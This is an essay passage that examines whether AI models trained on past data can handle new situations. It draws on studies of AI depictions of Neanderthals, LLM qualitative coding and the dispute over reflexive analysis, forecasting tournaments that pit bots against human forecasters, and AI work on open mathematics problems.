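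CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions, then converted every picture, paragraph and abstract into a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for similar content. Magnani and Clindaniel calculated the average distance between each type of AI output and the abstracts from each year. They averaged the 20 closest years to get a rough date for each type. This method dated the paragraphs to the early 1960s and the pictures to the late 1980s and early 1990s.

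The dates for the pictures are weak evidence that their content is old. Even output that matched the newest research perfectly would get a date of about 2013, the average of the 20 years up to 2023. Output that was equally close to every period would get a date near the middle of the range, probably in the 1970s or early 1980s.

The early 1960s date for the paragraphs is harder to dismiss, but uneven data may have affected it. At least three-quarters of the abstracts are more recent than any date the method produced, so the earlier years have far fewer abstracts each. An average of a few abstracts varies more by chance, which makes those years more likely to be among the closest or the furthest.

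The measure also mixes up content and style. About 82% of the paragraphs written without a mention of expertise fell outside every topic group found in the most relevant abstracts. A museum guide's description of a Neanderthal's day might also fall outside them, because it would not read like an abstract. The study did not compare the paragraphs with texts of this kind written by people.

The output itself gives clearer evidence of errors. The most typical pictures showed stooped, hairy figures like those in early twentieth-century drawings, and most of the figures were muscular men. Some pictures included thatched roofs, glass and metal, which did not exist until tens of thousands of years after the Neanderthals. The paragraphs were less wrong, but they simplified Neanderthal life by describing tools made only of stone, wood and hide.

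### Old sources, closed archives or poor interpretation

Outdated sources could explain the stoop and the body hair, but not the glass and metal, since no period of scholarship attributed either material to Neanderthals. DALL-E 3 may have added these from the images of "primitive" villages it was trained on.

Magnani and Clindaniel suggest that unequal access to research made the problem worse. They tried to collect whole articles but could get only 378, most of them from 1927 or earlier, largely because US copyright on those had expired. If AI developers faced similar limits, their models would have learned more from old research and popular websites than from recent articles behind paywalls. But OpenAI has not published the training data, and what Magnani and Clindaniel could download from one archive is only indirect evidence of what the data contained. The University of Maine's *Debrief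 features study on gap in generative AI* says the researchers found that accuracy depends on access to source information, but the experiment did not establish this because they never gave the models recent papers to see whether the errors disappeared.

The study also can't show that the models were unable to interpret evidence, because the prompts asked for a typical scene and supplied no evidence to weigh. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 that it was an expert, it described a broader diet, open-air shelters and child-rearing, which is closer to current research. The share of paragraphs outside the topic groups also fell to 51%. The model evidently had some better information that it didn't use by default, much as the legal models could recognise the older statutes they failed to apply.

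A tester could separate the explanations by giving a model recent articles that disagree, for example about whether Neanderthals could make fire, and asking what the evidence supports. If the model gave a well-argued answer, lack of access to such articles would be the likely cause of the earlier errors. If it repeated the old picture or only summarised each article, the problem would be how it interpreted them. The test would also need current models, because GPT-3.5 and DALL-E 3 were old by the time the study appeared and many newer systems can search for recent research.

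### Applying a codebook and creating themes

Qualitative researchers use "coding an interview" to mean two quite different jobs. Suppose a team has interviewed twenty nurses about a new rota. The team might write a codebook, a list of labels with definitions, and then mark the passages that fit each label. The label "loss of control", for example, could apply wherever a nurse says that managers decided something without asking her.

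Applying a codebook is pattern recognition, so agreement with a human coder is a reasonable test of a model. The raw percentage can be misleading, though. Imagine that a person and a model each apply the label to 10 of 100 passages, but choose the same passage only 4 times. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither chose, which makes 88%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

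$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.88. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. Kappa is therefore only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two people should also code the same passages, because a low score may mean that the definitions are too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

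Creating themes means deciding what the interviews are about. One researcher might build her analysis around fairness between colleagues, while another might focus on how the nurses protect time with their children, and both could support their themes from the transcripts. A model's theme could differ from both and still be worthwhile, or match one of them only because it was the most obvious choice. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of how well a model creates themes, and a high kappa for applying a codebook is little evidence that it can create them.

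Unfamiliar material also causes different problems in the two jobs. If a model mislabels a passage because it misunderstands ward slang, a colleague can check the passage and correct the label. But if the nurses describe an experience that nobody has written about, a model may file it under a broad theme such as "work-life balance". Such a theme is hard to call wrong, like the general topics that LLMs produced for specialised document collections.

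### The dispute over reflexive analysis

In some qualitative research, the researcher's own position is part of the method. A researcher who used to be a nurse, for example, would ask how her years on the wards affect what she notices, and keep asking as her interpretation develops. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke's reflexive thematic analysis, a well-known approach of this kind, does not treat agreement between coders as a goal.

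In December 2025, Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and two colleagues published an open letter, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey et al., 2025), on behalf of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, summarises their three reasons: generative AI is incapable of making meaning, qualitative research needs to be done by people, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content. The last reason, which the letter describes as more ethical than methodological, would apply even if the models did excellent work.

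The other two reasons, that models do qualitative analysis badly and that only a person can do it, are easy to confuse but need different kinds of support. A comparison Holyoak makes about art helps separate them. People define a shoe by what it does, so anything that protects a foot in the right way counts, but they define a footprint by its origin, so a perfect copy that no foot made is a fake. The first reason is a claim about what models can do, which good enough output could prove wrong, while the second is a claim about where the analysis comes from.

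The claim that AI can't make meaning could be of either type. If it predicts that a model's interpretations will be shallow or wrong, the poetry studies are relevant, though they tested poems and not interviews. Woon's grades are evidence against the strongest version of this prediction, but his complaint about missing feeling supports a weaker one. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, also reads the claim as a prediction and argues that it contradicts what researchers find when they use the tools carefully. But if the claim is that making meaning requires having lived and felt something, no output could refute it, however good.

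The view that a person must do the work is strongest when the purpose is the researcher's own understanding. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (March 2026) makes a similar point about close reading, where the process of interpreting is itself valuable to the reader. Someone who hands over the reading loses that benefit, however good the summary is. But this doesn't show that a person's themes will be more accurate, and it matters less to a team that only wants to know how many nurses mentioned childcare. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin, 2025) extends the objection to qualitative coding more generally and argues that generative AI is not a valid method for it.

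Most of the letter's critics object to a complete ban, which is compatible with wanting people to remain in charge. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's main concerns but does not think they justify rejecting every use of generative AI. She proposes distinguishing AI-led from human-led analysis. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that total rejection could stop methods from developing and isolate qualitative research from other fields. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI is not a single method. Researchers can configure many open models for their own purposes, and these models' sensitivity to context may suit qualitative work.

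Researchers still disagree over whether they can use a model without giving up part of the interpretation. Goh quotes the letter as calling generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis". That seems too strong when a researcher reads every transcript, develops her own themes and then asks a model to find passages that contradict them. It is more convincing when she starts from a model's themes and reads only the quotations it selected, because she may never notice what it left out.

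Researchers could measure part of this effect by having two equal groups analyse the same interviews, with one group seeing a model's themes before starting and the other only after finishing. If the first group developed fewer themes of its own, that would be evidence that the order of work matters, even when a person makes every final decision.

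## Whether systems trained on the past can handle the unprecedented

Nobody may ever be able to confirm a new reading of a poem, but a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, and mathematicians can check a proof. Forecasting and discovery are therefore useful for testing a general argument that lies behind many doubts about models and interpretation:

1. A model learns from past data.
2. Past data do not settle what to think in some situations.
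3. Handling those situations well takes a theory or judgement that learning from past data does not supply.

The conclusion that a model will handle such situations badly follows from the three premises only if "past data" means the same thing throughout. In the first premise it means the model's training data, but in the second it has to mean everything people knew at the time, since otherwise the model could look up what its training lacked.

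### Heavier-than-air flight

*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) argues that an LLM can only restate what people have already written, because it predicts words from statistical associations in old text. A person can hold a belief that the evidence does not yet support, work out what would make it true, and run experiments to produce the missing evidence. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between belief and evidence a "data-belief asymmetry".

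The main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that people would never fly. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, agreed. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's aircraft failed in public, the New York Times estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December. Wilbur Wright had admitted in a 1900 letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother divided the task into three problems (lift, propulsion and steering), built a wind tunnel, and found that the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had overestimated lift.

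Felin and Holweg also imagine an LLM trained on everything written up to 1633. They argue that, despite Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the sun, it would answer that the Earth is at the centre, because far more texts said so. Its answers would be more likely to support the astronomer Tycho Brahe's astrology than Galileo's astronomy, because in their view an LLM can only treat frequent claims as true.

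This is more accurate for a model trained only to predict text than for one that developers have trained further. How often something appears in the training text does influence LLMs, as the tests with unusual number bases suggested. But later training can reward a model for solving problems correctly, even when the solutions are rare in that text, and a user can ask it for the best case for a minority view. Most educated people in 1633 also believed that the Earth stood still. The thought experiment therefore gives a reason to expect a model to follow the consensus, but no reason to expect it to do worse than most people.

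The flight example has a similar weakness. Felin and Holweg concede that they picked a case in which an unpopular belief proved correct, and that it is hard to tell beforehand which beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time. People therefore cannot rely on holding on to a belief against the evidence. In any case, the Wright brothers used evidence. They requested records of earlier attempts from the Smithsonian Institution, studied Lilienthal's data and watched how birds positioned their wings in a turn. LeConte also had data about birds, but he thought their weight was what mattered.

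The Wright brothers differed from their rivals in which facts they treated as relevant and which experiments they chose to run. This is the most persuasive part of Felin and Holweg's case, and it has some experimental support, since a transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted them very well without learning the law of force behind them. Felin and Holweg add in a footnote that future AI systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they consider human.

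### Missiles in Cuba

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, applies the argument to intelligence analysis. The book describes 38 days in 1962 when American spy planes did not fly over Cuba because officials disagreed about the danger. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

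The example is good evidence that reasoning from precedent is dangerous, but the analysts in it were people, so it can't show that people avoid this danger better than models do. Brenner's other examples are also human errors. Israel's military intelligence chief was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, and in 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because it seemed too improbable.

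A model might have helped with the wargame, since it can work through improbable scenarios with little effort and has no reputation to protect. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, consider scenario generation a promising use, partly because they think generative AI is less prone to human biases. Brenner doubts that a humanlike system would escape them. His doubt is reasonable because LLMs learn from human writing, but a system could still be useful if its biases differed from those of the officers.

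The lack of photographs also mattered. When flights resumed and a plane photographed the missile sites, analysts could identify them without a new theory of Soviet behaviour. The CIA's director, John McCone, had already suspected missiles because new air-defence sites on the island seemed meant to protect something. The evidence was compatible with both his view and the analysts' view, and the analysts gave more weight to precedent.

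Brenner (2026) makes a stronger argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, but it applies equally to people. The same situation can develop in several ways, and governments react to one another's moves, which changes what a forecaster is trying to predict, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. Brenner therefore expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprises.

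### New facts and new experiments

A model is trained on past data, but people can give it new facts when they use it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, gives two examples. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. A model could use these new facts without needing a new theory.

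New information helps a model less when it has to change how it reasons. For example, Gemini had trouble using explanations of Kalamang grammar, and models failed to check the dates in the Chinese legal cases.

Felin and Holweg's best reply is that people produce new facts as well as taking them in, as the Wright brothers did with their wind tunnel. A model can do this too if someone connects it to a program, a game or a laboratory. For example, GPT-6 Astra tested guesses about hidden rules in ARC-AGI-3, a successor to puzzles that Felin and Holweg cite as a challenge for the LLMs of 2024. But historians often can't run experiments, and in those cases neither can a model, since no tool could rerun the summer of 1962 without the Soviet missiles sent to Cuba.

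### Familiar parts and too many combinations

Past data don't settle some situations, but those situations differ in how new they are. Soviet missiles in Cuba were a new combination of familiar things. The Soviet Union had missiles, ships to carry them and an ally close to the United States. Any analyst could have described the possibility, and so could a model that combines known parts, but the difficulty was deciding how probable it was.

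The number of combinations makes this difficult. An analyst following 50 possible developments has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three to consider. Hardly any will ever matter, and she cannot tell which ones to worry about just by listing them. Listing combinations would not help at all with the merchants' green door, because the phrase had a private meaning.

People also learn from the past, but they need much less of it. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in five years, while LLMs of early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion tokens, roughly 360,000 times as many. They take this as a sign that children form theories that go beyond what they hear. The gap is good evidence that people learn language more efficiently, which could be an advantage where precedents are few. But a model also goes beyond its data whenever it answers a question that the data leave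 open. Testing can show how well it does so, and forecasting provides many tests.

### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

Testing a model on past events is quick because the tester already knows the answers, but the model may have learned them too, which forecasters call leakage. Telling the model to forget them does not solve the problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models told to forget what happened did not behave as if they had never learned it.

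Some testers let models search only a frozen set of old documents, which prevents leakage through web searches but not through training. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one such test, Bench to the Future 2, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025. Even a model that has not seen the outcome may benefit from recent training. The forecasting company FutureSearch found no sign of foreknowledge in a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches, but could not rule out that knowing more recent news had helped the model search better.

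Asking about future events is more reliable. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, does this in its FutureEval series. No model can have memorised the answers, though many of the questions closely resemble old ones. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and a forecaster could start from the figures for earlier quarters. Another was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March. OpenAI had never filed for one, but a forecaster could draw on the record of thousands of other companies that had.

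Forecasters usually do well to expect little change. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. FutureSearch found that Opus 5 often did well by correctly predicting that something would not happen before a deadline. Expecting little change is sensible for most questions, but it also led the CIA to conclude wrongly in 1962 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

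The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If 80% of the answers turn out to be "no", someone who always says 20% scores 0.16 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

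### Bots against professional forecasters

The best human forecasters were clearly ahead of the best models in 2024. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives Brier scores (lower is better) from that year for ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.096 and the general public scored 0.121. The best models scored 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets.

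Metaculus compares a team of ten bots more directly with a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros). It picks the bots by their results on questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't be selected because it was lucky on the questions both teams answered. The table gives the results up to summer 2026 from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

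| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but there are too few questions to establish that the two teams are now equal. In spring, with 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The best individual Pros also remain ahead, and in the summer four of them beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the close result depends on using the strongest bots.

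In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question was whether a hantavirus outbreak linked to the ship MV Hondius would affect at least five people who had not been passengers. Jeffrey Liang estimated that he built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

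The win is impressive, but the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about the next four months. Entrants can also rank higher by answering more questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but also 33rd out of the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

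### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench has dataset questions, which continue a series such as share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction sites and often concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In the spring, the best AI had scored 0.059 on those questions against the superforecasters' 0.039 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

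The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. It says this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little, although they do better in teams. It also objects to the questions. One market question asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can approach with temperature data, much like a dataset question. Good Judgment also cites the Pros' large leads over bots on Metaculus, but those leads had almost disappeared in the 2026 tournaments. It sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to dispute that AI forecasts are as good.

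Good Judgment's more serious objection is that models may copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Copying is a sensible way to be accurate, but when a model repeats the price people have already put on a new situation, its score is evidence of their judgement more than its own. A fair test of how models handle the unprecedented would have to hide such prices or use questions on which nobody has bet.

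### Rare events

An average score is also a weak measure of how well a forecaster predicts rare events. Suppose a tournament has 1,000 questions about disasters, and ten of the disasters happen. One forecaster says 1% every time and scores 0.0099. Another gives 60% to five of the ten that happen and 1% to everything else, and scores 0.0058. The second forecaster warns of half the disasters with no false alarms, yet the difference in their scores is only about a fifth of the gap between the best AI and the superforecasters in spring 2026. With only 99 such questions, one would expect about one disaster.

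In Metaculus's spring analysis, bots did worse than Pros on yes-or-no questions and better on numerical ones, but Metaculus cautions against giving this much weight because the samples were small. A sample limited to genuine surprises would be even smaller.

Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed officials, academics and people in industry, and concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. They explain that training a model for such events is difficult because there is too little data. Most conflict datasets contained only dozens or hundreds of cases, whereas the researchers would ideally like tens of thousands, and in some regions nobody may be collecting such data at all. Weather is easier to forecast because even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, about which forecasters know a great deal.

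A developer could get more cases by counting riots and border skirmishes as well as invasions, but the training data would then come from a different population than the events that matter most. A single person can also set off a major event. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of the fruit seller who triggered the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire. Nobody was tracking him, and no intelligence service could track everyone like him.

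They therefore recommend using AI to monitor the conditions that make conflict more likely, and to work out possible consequences immediately after a shock. They compare this with predicting the path of a forest fire without knowing when somebody will strike the match. Their report came before the forecasting gains of 2026, but better reasoning would not supply data that nobody had collected.

Testers can check forecasts of unprecedented events for consistency without waiting for the outcome. If a model gives a 50% chance that a share price will rise and a 60% chance that it will rise by more than 5%, the forecasts can't both be right, because every rise of more than 5% is also a rise. Someone could buy a ticket from the model for 50p that pays £1 if the price rises, sell the model a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if the price rises by more than 5%, and make at least 10p whatever happened. Economists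 call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the inconsistency of models' forecasts by the largest guaranteed profit of this kind. It found substantial inconsistency, which irrelevant details in the prompt could increase tenfold. The events came from data on share returns, so the size of the effect may differ for politics or war. The result is still worrying for anyone who wants to rely on a model where there is no track record to check. Consistency alone would not make forecasts reliable, because a perfectly consistent forecaster could still have been sure that the Soviet Union would never put missiles in Cuba.

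### Open problems in mathematics

Felin and Holweg predicted that LLMs would not produce new knowledge except by fluke. Mathematics is a good test of this prediction because a proof is either correct or incorrect, regardless of how many people have written something similar.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems that he could not solve, and many are still open. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 of the open problems. In a run with a fixed budget, the model solved two, or about 3%. That success rate is low, but a model that could only repeat known answers should have solved none, because these problems had no known solution. However, "open" means that nobody has reported a solution, and an old paper may contain one that everybody has overlooked.

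Models have done better on problems that some mathematician had already solved but not published. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that in June the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems, which was below the level of top mathematicians. The two scores aren't comparable, since the problems differed in difficulty and the model in the June test may have been weaker. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster wrote in August that he had once doubted that LLMs could produce insights at the frontier of knowledge, but had changed his mind because they could now solve important open problems.

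A defender of Felin and Holweg could reply that Erdős had done an important part of the work by choosing the questions. Felin and Holweg consider formulating a problem a higher ability than solving one, and credit the Wright brothers with finding the right three problems. The Erdős test provides no evidence about whether an LLM can formulate problems, but it counts against the broader claim that an LLM cannot solve a new one.

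### A disputed enzyme

A model's contribution can be harder to establish outside mathematics. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reported that a group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

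Laboratory tests can show whether the enzyme system works as described, but not who discovered it. New information in a prompt lets a model go beyond its training, but that information may already contain most of the discovery. To find out, researchers could give one copy of the model the Copenhagen group's findings and another copy only what was public beforehand, then compare what the two propose. If only the first copy found the enzyme system, the group would deserve much of the credit, though the model might still have noticed something the group had missed.

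### From proofs to interpretations

A reliable check makes it worthwhile to try many times. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one proof is correct is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. A proof checker can discard the failed attempts, so the mathematician sees only correct proofs.

A model might also produce one excellent reading of a poem in 300 attempts, but somebody has to recognise it. The test of LLMs as judges of poetry readings suggested that another LLM may not be much help, and a person who reads all 300 may prefer the most familiar one. Success with proofs is therefore good evidence that a model can produce something new and correct, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which of several new readings is best.

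The gap is smaller when a reading has consequences that someone can check. Scholars could support their reading of *ku-ro* as "total" because the numbers on the tablets added up. If the merchants' green door stood for a loan, the firm's accounts might show a payment due at Michaelmas, and if it was a warehouse door, there might be a lease or a bill for paint. A model could suggest a dozen such readings and list the records that would count for or against each. The archivist could then check those records, but no such records could show why Hamlet delays.
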